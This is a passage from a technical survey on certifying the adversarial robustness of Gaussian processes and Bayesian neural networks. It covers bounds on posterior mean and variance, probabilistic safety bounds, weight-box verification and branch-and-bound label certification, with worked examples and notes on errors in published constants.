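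Patanè and colleagues replace this curved requirement with linear inequalities. Each rᵢ must lie between its lower and upper lines in φᵢ. Each φᵢ is a sum of terms, one per coordinate, and each term must lie between two lines in xⱼ. For the squared exponential kernel, those terms are parabolas, so the two lines are again a tangent and a chord. Every combination of x, φ and r that an input can produce satisfies the inequalities, but so do some that no input can produce. Minimising over this larger set gives a value q no greater than the true minimum, so s² − q is an upper bound on the variance throughout T.

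The result is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. A solver stops close to the minimum, and if it stops slightly above it, the variance bound is slightly too small. A careful implementation uses the solver's dual value, which approaches the minimum from below.

The same program bounds the variance of the difference f(x*) − f(x), which is needed for the probability bounds for sampled functions. Cardelli and colleagues add one unknown, the kernel value between x and x*. It enters the objective linearly, so the problem stays convex. If the prior variance depends on x, its maximum over T replaces s² in the upper bound and its minimum replaces s² in the lower bound.

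### The smallest variance in T

Finding the smallest variance means maximising rᵀSr, or equivalently minimising −rᵀSr. This objective is concave rather than convex, so it reaches its minimum over a region with flat sides at a corner, and many corners can be local minima. A box in N dimensions has 2^N corners, so checking them all is infeasible with even a hundred training points. Minimising a concave quadratic function under linear constraints is NP-hard in general, and no polynomial-time method is known.

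A certificate only needs a sound bound, though, and that is much cheaper. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) adapts an algorithm that Rosen and Pardalos published in 1986. The obstacle is that rᵀSr contains products of different unknowns, rᵢrⱼ, which a line in one variable cannot bound. Rotating the coordinates removes them. If u₁, …, u_N are the eigenvectors of S, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, and zᵢ = uᵢᵀr, then

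rᵀSr = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ².

Each term now involves a single number. Two linear programs per eigenvector find the lowest and highest value of zᵢ, say l and h, that the inequalities allow. Between those limits the chord lies above the parabola:

λᵢzᵢ² ≤ λᵢ((l + h)zᵢ − lh).

One more linear program maximises the sum of these chords under the same inequalities. Subtracting the result from s² gives a lower bound on the variance. The method requires 2N + 1 linear programs in total, whereas finding the exact answer may require an exponential search.

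The two-point example shows each step. With noise variance 0.01, the eigenvectors of S correspond to the sum and the difference of the two kernel values, and

rᵀSr = 0.271(r₁ + r₂)² + 2.862(r₁ − r₂)².

Over T = [0.2, 0.4], the inequalities put the sum between 1.9025 and 1.9128 and the difference between −0.0623 and 0.0623. For the upper bound on the variance, the quadratic program sets the sum to its smallest value and the difference to zero, which gives rᵀSr = 0.9807 and a variance of at most 0.0193. For the lower bound, the chords bound the sum's contribution by 0.9914 and the difference's by 0.0111. These total 1.0025, so the lower bound is −0.0025, which is uninformative because a variance is never negative.

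| Region T | Lower bound | True minimum | True maximum | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [0.2, 0.4] | −0.0025 | 0.0091 | 0.0094 | 0.0193 |
| [0.25, 0.35] | 0.0066 | 0.0093 | 0.0094 | 0.0119 |
| [0.275, 0.325] | 0.0088 | 0.0094 | 0.0094 | 0.0101 |

The bounds on the variance are much looser than those on the mean, even though they use the same lines. Close to the data, the variance is the small remainder after subtracting a number near 1 from 1. At x = 0.3 both kernel values are 0.9560, but the inequalities allow values as low as 0.9512. This half-percent error doubles the bound on the variance. Well-measured regions, where a GP is most useful, therefore need the smallest boxes.

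### Why smaller boxes give tighter bounds

Suppose φ ranges over an interval of width w and the second derivative of ψ there is at most M in absolute value. By Taylor's theorem, the midpoint tangent and the chord each differ from ψ by at most Mw²/8. In the two-point example, w is 0.12 and M is about 0.245, so the limit is 0.00044, and the actual gap in the mean's lower bound was 0.00042.

For the posterior mean, each training point contributes its error multiplied by the size of its weight. Halving the box roughly halves every w, which divides the total error by about four. Shrinking T from [0.2, 0.4] to [0.3, 0.4] and then to [0.35, 0.4] leaves the true minimum at 0.4330 and reduces the gap from 0.00042 to 0.00014 and then to 0.00004. The excess in the upper bound on the variance also falls by a factor of four at each step in the table.

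Large weights slow this down. If the two measured outputs had been 1 and −1, the weights would have been about 5.7 and −5.7, and the possible error in the mean would have been nearly eight times as large. Closely spaced data with little noise often produce large weights of opposite sign, whose contributions nearly cancel in the posterior mean but not in the possible error.

Patanè and colleagues prove convergence more generally. Their bounds on the mean and variance approach the true extremes as the box shrinks, provided that U approaches the true maximum of the φ sums. This holds for every kernel in their list for which U is exact, and also for the periodic kernel, because the separate maxima nearly coincide over a tiny box. The roughest Matérn kernel, exp(−r), violates the smoothness condition whenever T contains a training input, because its outer function exp(−√φ) has infinite slope at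 φ = 0. The chord and the midpoint tangent still give valid bounds because the function is convex, but near that input the error shrinks only in proportion to the width of the box, not to its square.

### What the bounds cost

Bounding the mean takes very little computation compared with training, which requires on the order of N³ steps for N training inputs. Cardelli and colleagues report that the time for the bound is proportional to NC, where C is 1 for the squared exponential kernel and the number of layers for the ReLU kernel. They treat the input dimension d as fixed, but computing the distances for all N inputs takes about Nd steps, or 784,000 for a thousand 784-pixel images.

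Bounding the variance takes far more computation. In the formulation of Patanè and colleagues, the unknowns are the d coordinates of x, the N kernel values, the N values of φ and the Nd coordinate terms. For the same thousand images, there are about 787,000 unknowns, and the lower bound requires 2,001 linear programs of that size. If the disturbance can alter only ten pixels, the terms for the other pixels are constants and about 12,000 unknowns remain. The formulation of Cardelli and colleagues has only d + N + 1 unknowns, because it bounds the kernel values without separate variables for φ.

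A sparse GP makes both computations smaller because its M inducing points replace the N training inputs. If the bounds over T are too loose, splitting T into smaller boxes and bounding each one can tighten them. Even with a sparse GP, however, the number of boxes grows exponentially in the worst case with the number of coordinates that can vary.

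## Bounding the probability that a sampled function changes too much

Probabilistic safety depends on the largest drop that a random function makes anywhere in T. The exact distribution of a GP's maximum over a region is known only for a few special processes, so Cardelli and colleagues bound the probability of too large a drop from above. They use two general inequalities for Gaussian processes, one for the expected maximum and one for how far the maximum can deviate from it.

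### Deriving the bound

Let g(x) = f(x*) − f(x) be the drop from the test point to x. Under the posterior, g is also a GP, because it is a difference of jointly Gaussian values. Its mean is μ(x*) − μ(x) and its variance is v(x*) + v(x) − 2c(x*, x), where c is the posterior covariance. A sampled function breaks the requirement exactly when the maximum of g over T exceeds δ.

The first step separates g into its mean and a random part ĝ with mean zero. The mean contributes at most M = μ(x*) − min μ(x), with the minimum taken over T, so

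P(max g > δ) ≤ P(max ĝ > δ − M).

This step loses some accuracy if the mean falls most at one point of T and the random part varies most at another.

The Borell-TIS inequality then bounds the tail. If ξ is the largest variance of g(x) in T, then for any u above the expected maximum,

P(max ĝ > u) ≤ exp(−(u − E[max ĝ])² / 2ξ).

T contains infinitely many points, but their number does not appear in the exponent. It affects the bound only through the expected maximum, which usually has no formula.

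Dudley's entropy integral supplies an upper bound on that expectation. For n Gaussian variables with mean zero and standard deviation at most σ, the expected maximum is at most σ√(2 ln n). This is useless for an infinite set, but nearby points have nearly equal values. Let ρ(x, x') be the posterior standard deviation of f(x) − f(x'), which serves as a distance between inputs, and let N(z) be the number of balls of radius z in this distance that it takes to cover T. Dudley's argument covers T with a few large balls, then with more and smaller ones, and moves from centre to centre towards each x. Every stage involves finitely many Gaussian changes, and the changes get smaller as their number grows. Adding up the stages gives

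E[max ĝ] ≤ 12 ∫₀^(R/2) √(ln N(z)) dz,

where R is the largest value of ρ between two points of T.

Only the number of balls remains. Suppose that T is a cube with side h in d dimensions, and that ρ(x, x') is at most κ times the Euclidean distance between x and x'. Then N(z) ≤ (1 + √d κh/z)^d, and the bound on the expected maximum becomes

J = 12 ∫₀^(R/2) √(d ln(1 + √d κh/z)) dz.

The prior is enough for finding κ, because data can only reduce the variance of a difference. For the squared exponential kernel, κ = s/ℓ. The methods for bounding the posterior mean and variance over a region supply M, ξ and R. Putting the steps together,

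P(∃x ∈ T : f(x*) − f(x) > δ | D) ≤ exp(−η²/2ξ), with η = δ − M − J.

The result holds only if η is positive. When η ≤ 0, the threshold does not exceed the bound on the expected maximum, and the theorem gives only the trivial probability bound of 1.

### Several outputs

For probabilistic invariance with n outputs, Cardelli and colleagues measure the change in the L1 norm. They first subtract the largest L1 change in the posterior mean from δ. If the random parts of the n changes add up to more than the remainder, at least one of them must exceed an nth of it. The union bound, which limits the probability that at least one of several events occurs by the sum of their probabilities, then gives

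P(∃x ∈ T : ‖f(x) − f(x*)‖₁ > δ | D) ≤ 2 Σᵢ exp(−ηᵢ²/2ξᵢ),

ηᵢ = (δ − max ‖μ(x) − μ(x*)‖₁)/n − Jᵢ.

The factor 2 accounts for both increases and decreases, and every ηᵢ must be positive. Dividing by n loosens the bound. With ten outputs, each may change by only a tenth of δ, while its Dudley term Jᵢ stays the same size. The L∞ norm avoids this loss because the change exceeds δ only if some output changes by more than δ, so one can test each output against the full δ.

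### An example with no data

The bound's looseness is easiest to see where the true answer is known, for example for the kernel exp(−(x − x')²/2) with no measurements, x* = 0 and T = [−0.01, 0.01].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M | Largest drop in the posterior mean | 0 |
| h | Side of T | 0.02 |
| κ | Limit on ρ per unit of distance | 1 |
| R | Largest ρ between two points of T | 0.02 |
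| ξ | Largest variance of the drop | 0.0001 |
| J | Dudley's bound on the expected maximum | 0.162 |

Over such a short interval a sampled function is almost a straight line, and its slope at 0 is a standard Gaussian variable. The largest drop is therefore 0.01 times the absolute slope. Its expected value is about 0.008, and Dudley's bound is twenty times as large.

At δ = 0.15, η is negative and the theorem is vacuous, although the true probability is below 10⁻⁵⁰. At δ = 0.2, η is 0.038 and the bound is about 0.0008. The true probability equals 0.0008 at a threshold of 0.034, so the certificate is sound, but the drop it allows at this risk level is about six times as large as necessary.

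A program must check the sign of η before squaring it. At δ = 0.05, η is −0.112, and without the check the program would return a value less than 10⁻²⁷, when the true probability is about 6 × 10⁻⁷.

Nearly all of the looseness comes from J. If J were replaced with the exact expected maximum of 0.008, the Borell-TIS inequality would certify a 1% risk at δ = 0.038, compared with 0.026 for the exact calculation and 0.193 for the full theorem. More data does not fix this, because R is at most κ√d h, so the logarithm in the integral is never below ln 3 and J is at least 6.3√d times √ξ. The theorem therefore cannot certify any threshold below 6.3 times the standard deviation of the most uncertain change in one dimension, or below 31 times that standard deviation for a patch of 25 pixels.

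Splitting T into pieces first helps a great deal in low dimensions. The derivation still works for pieces that do not contain x*, and the union bound adds up the results. J shrinks in proportion to the size of the pieces. The table shows the effect of cutting the example's interval into 20 pieces.

| δ | True probability | Theorem on T | Theorem on 20 pieces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.03 | 0.003 | No bound | 0.35 |
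| 0.05 | 0.0000006 | No bound | 0.0004 |
| 0.15 | Below 10⁻⁵⁰ | No bound | Below 10⁻⁴³ |
| 0.2 | Below 10⁻⁸⁸ | 0.0008 | Below 10⁻⁷⁹ |

Most image problems would need far too many pieces for this remedy.

### Errors in the published constants

The theorem is correct, but the supplement to the preprint contains errors that matter to anyone who implements it. The most serious concerns R, which is a standard deviation. The triangle inequality gives R ≤ 2√ξ, but the supplement has 2ξ, which is twice a variance. In the example, this would make J about 0.003, less than the true expected maximum of 0.008. The final probability bound still holds there, but it fails with 100 input coordinates that each vary by 0.001 under the same kind of kernel. At δ = 0.06, the theorem with the faulty constant gives a risk of about 1%, while the true probability is above 99.9%.

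The supplement also omits the factor ½ from the upper limit of Dudley's integral. This error doesn't compromise safety because it overestimates J (0.27 instead of 0.16 in the example), but it would make the bound vacuous at δ = 0.2. The supplement also uses κ = √2 s, which is valid only for length-scales of at least about 0.7 in the units used to measure T. With a length-scale of 0.1, the correct value is 10s.

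Two further slips affect only the written proofs. The Borell-TIS inequality is written without the minus sign in its exponent, and the proof for several outputs has "for all" outputs where it should be "for some".

### The regression and image experiments

Cardelli and colleagues first tested their bounds on a regression problem with two inputs. They generated 128 training points, labelled them with a noisy quadratic polynomial, and fitted a squared exponential GP by maximum likelihood. They compared two test points, the origin and (3, 3), allowing each coordinate to vary by 0.1. The origin is a saddle point of the posterior mean, where both mean and variance are nearly flat. At (3, 3), the mean changes quickly and the variance is high.

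For comparison, they sampled 10,000 functions from the posterior and evaluated each on a grid of 2,025 points around the test point. The grid can miss drops between its points but cannot add any, so apart from sampling error the estimate is below the true probability and the theorem's bound is above it. For δ between 0 and 0.2, the bounds were consistently higher at (3, 3) than at the origin, as expected, and the gap between bound and estimate was also wider there. The bounds ranked the two points correctly, but they are a poorer guide to the size of the risk at uncertain points, where a user would most like to know it. Cardelli and colleagues released their code, so readers can check which constants produced the plotted values.

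The second experiment used a GP with the ReLU kernel to classify MNIST digits, treating classification as regression on the labels. The main model had 1,000 training images and a kernel corresponding to two hidden layers. Accuracy on the full test set ranged from 77% with 100 training images to 95% with 2,000. SIFT, an image-processing method, selected 14 conspicuous patches from three digits. T allowed changes to one patch at a time, with each pixel changing by at most γ, which was set first to 0.05 and then to 0.15.

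The experiment showed no clear relation between how prominent a patch was, as measured by SIFT, and how robust the model was to changes in it. This is a reason to be cautious about defences that protect only the most prominent features, although 14 patches is a small sample. There were too many pixels to check these bounds by sampling functions on a grid, so the differences between patches could partly reflect differences in how loose the bounds are.

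### Infinitely wide networks and finite ones

The MNIST experiment was also meant to give insight into neural networks. In a fully connected network with independent random weights, the input to each neuron is a sum of contributions from the layer before. By the central limit theorem, these sums become Gaussian as the layers widen, and in the infinite-width limit the network's output is a GP. Radford Neal first recognised this connection. The limiting kernel depends on the number of layers, the activation function and the variances of the weights and biases, and one can compute it layer by layer.

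The certificate is exact for the GP in the sense that the theorem applies without approximating the model. For a network, Cardelli and colleagues describe the analysis as "only approximate". The distribution of the network's outputs approaches that of the GP as the width grows, but the limit theorem does not quantify the difference at a given width, such as 500. A bound of 1% for the GP could therefore correspond to a true risk of 2% or 10% for the network. The GP posterior also represents Bayesian inference over all weights, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights, which need not behave like a typical sample from that posterior.

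*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* (2024) replaces the limit theorem with computable error bounds. It approximates a finite network by a mixture of GPs and bounds the Wasserstein distance between them, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. Part of the method replaces a Gaussian with N separate points, which gives a squared error of roughly 4 ln N/N², or about 0.002 for N = 100.

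An engineer could use such a distance to transfer a certificate. If the squared distance between the two models' distributions for the drop at one input is at most W², then for any t > 0, the network's probability of a drop above δ is at most the approximating model's probability of a drop above δ − t, plus W²/t². Covering all of T would still require an error bound that holds for every input at once.

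### Measuring the safe weights of a Bayesian neural network

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed value for each. Certificates for GPs do not carry over to BNNs. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) explain in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* that the usual training methods give the weights a Gaussian distribution, but the network is nonlinear, so its outputs are not Gaussian. One could approximate the BNN by a GP and certify the GP, but the guarantee would apply to the GP, not the BNN.

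The corresponding property for a BNN is the posterior probability of drawing weights that are safe on all of T:

P_safe = P(f_w(x) ∈ S for every x ∈ T | D).

Here w is the vector of all weights and biases, f_w is the network with those parameters, and S is a set of safe outputs, such as those in which the correct class has the highest score. A BNN is simpler than a GP in one respect, because finitely many numbers determine each of its functions. The task is to find the total posterior probability of the safe weight vectors, which requires neither Dudley's integral nor the Borell-TIS inequality.

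The earliest method estimates this probability by sampling. *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) draws networks from the posterior, analyses each one with existing tools for ordinary networks, and sets the accuracy of the estimate in advance. For example, by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,060 sampled networks are enough to estimate P_safe to within 0.05 with 99% confidence, regardless of how many weights the network has.

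Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues wanted a lower bound with no sampling error. Their method draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it from an interval for each weight. It checks whether every network in the box is safe for every input in T. If so, the box's posterior probability counts towards the lower bound. When the weights are independent Gaussians, that probability is a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities and has an exact formula.

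For example, let f_w(x) = wx be a network with a single weight w, which is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Let T = [0.9, 1.1], and let outputs from 0 to 1.5 be safe. For weights in [0.7, 1.3], the output lies between 0.63 and 1.43, so the whole box is safe, and it holds 86.6% of the posterior. Adding the safe boxes [0, 0.7] and [1.3, 1.36] raises the lower bound to 96.4%, compared with a true value of 96.5%.

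For a full network, the check uses interval bound propagation, which computes an interval for each neuron, layer by layer. Both the weights and the neuron values vary, so each step multiplies two intervals, and the minimum and maximum of each product occur at combinations of their endpoints, of which there are four. Linear bound propagation uses linear functions as bounds instead of constants, which gives tighter results but takes longer.

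The boxes must not overlap, or the method would count some probability twice. An implementation should cut overlapping boxes into non-overlapping pieces. Replacing two of them with one larger box around both would include unchecked weights.

### What the first certificates achieved

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a BNN with 512 hidden neurons. Two properties required the network to recommend descending, or climbing, throughout regions where that was the right advice. Interval bounds gave lower bounds on P_safe of 0.974 and 0.970. Linear bounds raised these to 0.980 and 0.987 but took about five times as long to compute. For two further properties, which ruled out one of these recommendations throughout a region, both methods gave a lower bound of 0.9999.

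On MNIST, they certified P_safe above 0.9 for more than half of 100 test images, using networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons. With 512 neurons per layer, the average bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. Both results allow each pixel to change by only 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. Neighbouring grey levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart, so T contains no 8-bit image other than the original. The results show that the computation scales to large networks, but not that the networks resist a realistic attack. For networks with one hidden layer, the limit was 0.025, or about six grey levels.

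The main obstacle is the number of weights. A network with 784 inputs, 64 hidden neurons and 10 outputs has 50,890 weights and biases. A box that extends three posterior standard deviations either side of the mean for every weight contains about 10⁻⁶⁰ of the probability, because each weight has a 0.9973 probability of falling within its range and these probabilities are multiplied together. At five standard deviations, the box contains 97%. A useful box therefore has to be wide in every direction, which makes the safety check harder to pass. The method works best when the posterior is very narrow, which makes the BNN close to an ordinary network.

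This weakens the case for preferring a certified bound to a statistical one. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues argue that safety-critical uses need certified values. But a statistical bound does not get looser as weights are added, and sampling about 4,300 networks would raise the confidence in the earlier example from 99% to 99.9999999%. Each sampled network still needs a safety check over T, which can take a lot of computation or be inconclusive. However, the posterior is an approximation, and its error is likely to be much larger than the remaining one-in-a-billion chance that the statistical bound is wrong.

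### Tighter bounds and newer uses

Later work improved the search for boxes. In 2023, Wicker and colleagues added unsafe boxes, in which every weight vector breaks the requirement for some input in T. Subtracting the total probability of these boxes from 1 gives an upper bound on P_safe. This lets an engineer distinguish an unsafe network from one that the method merely failed to certify.

In *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024) keep the lower bound and improve the boxes. They expand each box step by step, using the network's gradient to decide how far to go in each direction, and report bounds up to 40% tighter than earlier methods on MNIST and CIFAR10. They also explain that the most exact tools for ordinary networks, which use mixed-integer linear programming, do not apply directly because successive layers multiply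 the unknown weights together, making the problem nonlinear.

Other methods bound different quantities. *BNN-DP* (Adams, Patanè and colleagues) works through the layers with dynamic programming to bound the BNN's prediction over T, which corresponds to the prediction range of a GP. *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses conditional value at risk, the average outcome among a chosen share of the worst cases. If two BNNs each fail with probability 5%, one by a small margin and the other catastrophically, they have the same P_safe but different conditional values at risk. The paper's guarantee is again statistical, because it rests on sampled networks.

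Training can also make a network easier to certify. *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) changes the likelihood so that the posterior favours weights with good worst-case predictions around the training inputs. The prior also appears to matter. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) compares priors using probabilities of this kind, and the standard Gaussian prior had the smallest share of safe results and the largest share of unsafe ones.

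Boxes of weights are also useful outside Bayesian models, because a network's stored weights may be inexact. *NNV3* (2026), which describes an expanded verification tool, draws on ModelStar, a method for verifying networks under such weight changes.

The newest use is in federated learning, in which several clients train models on private data and a server combines them. *Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which the server averages the clients' weights once. Certifying each client does not certify the average, because two safe weight vectors can have an unsafe one halfway between them. The method therefore takes one box from each client, averages the boxes, and checks whether the result is safe. If it is, the product of the clients' box probabilities counts towards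 the bound.

That product shrinks quickly. If each of five clients contributes a box with 90% of its posterior, the combination holds 59%. In experiments on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images, average bounds from combined client boxes ranged from 23% to 47%. Searching for boxes directly in the distribution of the averaged weights gave average bounds of 73% to 91%. Both methods give lower bounds on the same probability, so the lower figures reflect the method of proof rather than a less safe model.

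Even the better figures come from a special case. To study how to combine boxes rather than realistic uncertainty, Mohammadi and colleagues fixed the posterior standard deviation of every weight at 0.00001 after training. They also limited pixel changes to 0.001. Their widest boxes extend seven standard deviations from a randomly drawn weight vector and hold about 96% of the posterior probability with 64 hidden neurons and 93% with 128. Where the interval check accepted every sampled network, the direct bounds were 95.7% and 92.7%, so almost all of the shortfall from 100% comes from weights outside the box.

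Recent papers on "probabilistic verification" often address a different problem, in which the weights are fixed and the inputs are random. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds up the probabilities of safe and unsafe boxes much as the BNN methods do, but the boxes contain inputs rather than weights. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits cases by whether individual neurons are active, which works better when there are many inputs.

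## Certifying that a decision stays the same within a region

Many systems act on a single answer from a GP, such as a class label or an estimated force, and never sample a function from the posterior. They need a proof that the answer stays the same throughout T. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2020) gave a way to prove this for classifiers, and Patanè and colleagues extended it to regression in their 2022 journal version. The method converts bounds on the posterior mean and variance into bounds on the model's answer, then splits T into smaller boxes until the bounds are tight enough.

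### Bounding a class probability

A two-class GP has one hidden function, with posterior mean μ(x) and variance v(x). If the sigmoid is the probit Φ(λf), where λ sets its steepness, the probability of the first class is

π(x) = Φ(μ(x) / √(λ⁻² + v(x))).

This probability rises with the mean, and a larger variance pulls it towards 0.5. Within the bounds, the probability is therefore lowest at the lowest mean, with the largest variance if that mean is positive and the smallest if it is negative. It is highest at the highest mean, with the smallest variance if that mean is positive and the largest if it is negative.

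Suppose that over T the mean lies in [0.5, 0.9] and the variance in [0.2, 0.4], with λ = 1. Then

lowest: Φ(0.5/√1.4) = 0.664

highest: Φ(0.9/√1.2) = 0.794.

The true range may be narrower, because the lowest mean and the largest variance can occur at different points of T. A program has to check the sign of the mean before choosing the variance. If the lowest mean were −0.2, the correct lower bound would be 0.428. Choosing the wrong variance would give 0.433, which is too high to be a sound bound.

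The logistic sigmoid, σ(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), has no such formula. The 2020 method divides the possible values of f into intervals. On each interval, it replaces σ with its value at the left end and multiplies that by the smallest probability, over all x in T, that f(x) falls in the interval. The sum of these products is a lower bound on the class probability. The smallest probability for an interval occurs at the mean farthest from the interval's midpoint and at either the smallest or the largest variance.

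The bound takes the worst case separately for each interval, so it may use a mean of 0.9 for one and 0.5 for another. This can make it very loose on a wide box. With the ranges above and very thin intervals, the worst-case probabilities of the intervals add up to only 0.59 instead of 1, and the lower bound is about 0.39, which is too low to certify even the label.

This is avoidable because the logistic probability, like the probit, rises with the mean and moves towards 0.5 as the variance grows, so its extremes come from the same pairs of mean and variance. Evaluating the integral for those two Gaussians gives a range from 0.613 to 0.703. Intervals are still useful for bounding the numerical error in each integral, which is at most 1/n if σ rises by 1/n across each of n intervals.

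### When the variance affects the decision

The variance does not affect a two-class label when the threshold is the usual 0.5. The probit and logistic functions are both symmetric about f = 0, so a mean of zero gives a probability of exactly 0.5 whatever the variance, and a positive mean gives more. To certify the label, an engineer only has to show that the mean keeps its sign throughout T. This saves much computation, because the variance takes far longer to bound than the mean.

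*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* criticises an earlier method by Smith and colleagues (2019) for using the mean and ignoring the model's uncertainty. The objection is fair if the system uses the probability, but ignoring the uncertainty does no harm if the system uses only the label.

With any other threshold, the decision also depends on the variance. A system that acts only when the probit probability is above 0.75 needs a mean of at least 0.74 when the variance is 0.2, and at least 0.80 when it is 0.4. In the example, the range from 0.664 to 0.794 includes 0.75, so the first calculation does not establish whether the system would act throughout T.

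With three or more classes, the variance can change the label even when every mean stays the same. Suppose each class has a hidden function, and the softmax turns the hidden values into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the values are known to be exactly 0.1 for class A and 0 for classes B and C, A has probability 0.356 and the others have 0.322 each, so the label is A. If B's value becomes very uncertain, with its mean still 0, then about half the time it is far above the others and B gets nearly all the probability. The rest of the time B gets almost none. B's average probability approaches 0.5 and A's falls towards 0.26, so the label changes to B.

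### Several classes and regression

The multi-class bound extends the interval method to C hidden functions by cutting the C-dimensional space of hidden values into boxes. Within a box, the softmax probability of a class is lowest at the corner where that class has its smallest value and every other class has its largest, so no search is needed. Bounding the probability that the hidden values fall in the box is harder. The method writes this probability as a product of one-dimensional Gaussian probabilities, starting with the probability that the last value lies in its interval, then the probability that the one before it does given the last, and so on. It then bounds each factor over all x in T and all the values on which the factor is conditioned.

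The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of classes. With twenty intervals per function, there are 8,000 boxes for three classes and about 10¹³ for ten. Training a separate two-class model for each class and picking the class with the highest score takes less computation, because it needs only one set of two-class bounds per class.

The 2020 paper points out a sharper test than comparing the classes' separate probability ranges, which is to bound the smallest difference, over T, between the predicted class's probability and the highest of the others. The label stays the same throughout T if that difference stays positive.

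For regression, certification needs only the posterior mean. Given lower and upper bounds on the mean over T, the larger of their distances from the mean at x* is a certified δ. In the earlier example with training inputs at 0 and 0.6, the mean at x* = 0.3 is 0.4780 and the bounds over T = [0.2, 0.4] are 0.4326 and 0.5189, so the mean is δ-robust for δ = 0.046.

### The branch-and-bound algorithm

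When the first bounds are too loose, the algorithm divides the region T to find the minimum class probability to within a tolerance ε.

1. Put T on a list of boxes. Set the lower bound on the minimum to minus infinity and the upper bound to plus infinity.
2. Repeat steps 3 to 8 while the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by more than ε.
3. Remove from the list the box with the smallest lower bound, since the minimum could be lowest there.
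4. Bound the hidden function's mean and variance over that box.
5. Convert them into a lower bound on the class probability in the box.
6. Evaluate the model at a point in the box. The minimum cannot be higher than the value there, so this gives an upper bound.
7. If the two bounds for the box differ by more than ε, cut the box in two and put both halves on the list. Each half starts with the bounds of its parent.
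8. Update the overall bounds. The lower bound is the smallest lower bound of any box, and the upper bound is the smallest value found so far.

Applying the same steps to the negative of the probability gives the maximum. In regression, the posterior mean replaces the class probability, so step 5 is unnecessary.

The choice of point in step 6 affects the speed. Bounding the mean and variance produces four inputs that attain those bounds. The 2020 implementation evaluates the model at all four and keeps the best value.

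In the regression example, one split is enough to find the minimum of the mean to within 0.0002. Over [0.2, 0.4], the lower bound is 0.4326 and the mean at x = 0.4 is 0.4330, a gap of 0.0004. After the split, the lower bound is 0.4779 on the left half and 0.4329 on the right. The left half cannot contain the minimum because its lower bound is above 0.4330. The gap on the right half is 0.00014, which is within the 0.0002 tolerance, so the search ends.

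In step 8, a correct program includes the bounds of finished boxes when it computes the overall lower bound. The 2020 paper describes the overall bound as the smallest among the boxes still on the list. This omits any box that has met the tolerance, because step 3 removed it and step 7 did not put its halves back. A program that followed the description literally would ignore the right half in the example and return 0.4779 as a lower bound for a mean that falls to 0.4330.

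### Convergence and early stopping

The algorithm reaches any tolerance ε > 0 in finitely many steps. The proof in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* assumes that the mean and variance change at a limited rate with x. Replacing the sigmoid with a step function of 2/ε intervals (100 for ε = 0.02) adds an error of at most ε/2. The remaining error is also at most ε/2 if the boxes are small enough, because the mean and variance are then nearly constant within each one. Repeated halving eventually makes every box that small, provided that the algorithm does not keep cutting along the same coordinate, which it can avoid by always cutting the longest side.

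Every pair of overall bounds the algorithm computes is valid, so a user can stop at any time. For a two-class label, it makes sense to stop as soon as the label is certified or an adversarial example is found. The label is certified if the lower bound on the correct class's probability rises above 0.5. An evaluated point is an adversarial example if the correct class's probability there is below 0.5. If a run with a tolerance ε of 0.02 ends with bounds of 0.49 and 0.51, the question is still undecided and the run needs a smaller ε.

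The procedure finishes in finite time but can be slow, because in the worst case the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can vary. If the bounds become tight only once each side is an eighth of its original length, two inputs need up to 64 boxes and ten inputs need up to about a billion.

The 2020 paper measured this on a laptop, using 50 images of handwritten digits. With a tolerance of 0.025 and pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, that could change by up to 0.25 in either direction, the average time grew from under 5 seconds to almost 250 seconds beyond seven pixels. When the largest change was 0.125, ten pixels still took only a few seconds, so the size of T mattered as much as the number of pixels. Tightening the tolerance was less of a problem. With five pixels and the larger change, reaching a tolerance of 0.01 took less than two seconds on average.

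### What the 2020 and 2022 experiments found

The conference paper used three main datasets. Synthetic2D contains 1,200 artificial points in two dimensions, with one class shifted along each axis. SPAM contains 4,601 emails, of which 60% are benign, and the model used 11 of the 57 recorded features. The third dataset contains 8,403 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. The 2022 version added Fashion-MNIST.

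The conference paper compared the method with an attack by enlarging T step by step around one test point from Synthetic2D, one from SPAM and two from MNIST. The attack, which Grosse and colleagues published in 2018, follows the model's gradient. The bounds showed that adversarial examples existed near all four points, but the attack found one only in the SPAM case. For the MNIST images it failed even when the selected pixels could take any value. The SPAM model was nearly linear around the test point, so following the gradient worked there. At the Synthetic2D point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so a larger disturbance only took the attack further in the wrong direction.

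The four points show why a failed attack is poor evidence of safety. They were chosen for illustration, so they give little indication of how often such attacks fail, and an attack that restarts from many places might have succeeded.

The main comparison measured the difference between the highest and lowest class probability in T for each of 50 randomly chosen test points per dataset. A smaller difference meant greater robustness. Models trained with expectation propagation were about five times as robust as those trained with the Laplace approximation on Synthetic2D and MNIST, and the advantage was smallest on SPAM. The paper also measured how far each approximation was from a reference posterior computed by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slower sampling method.

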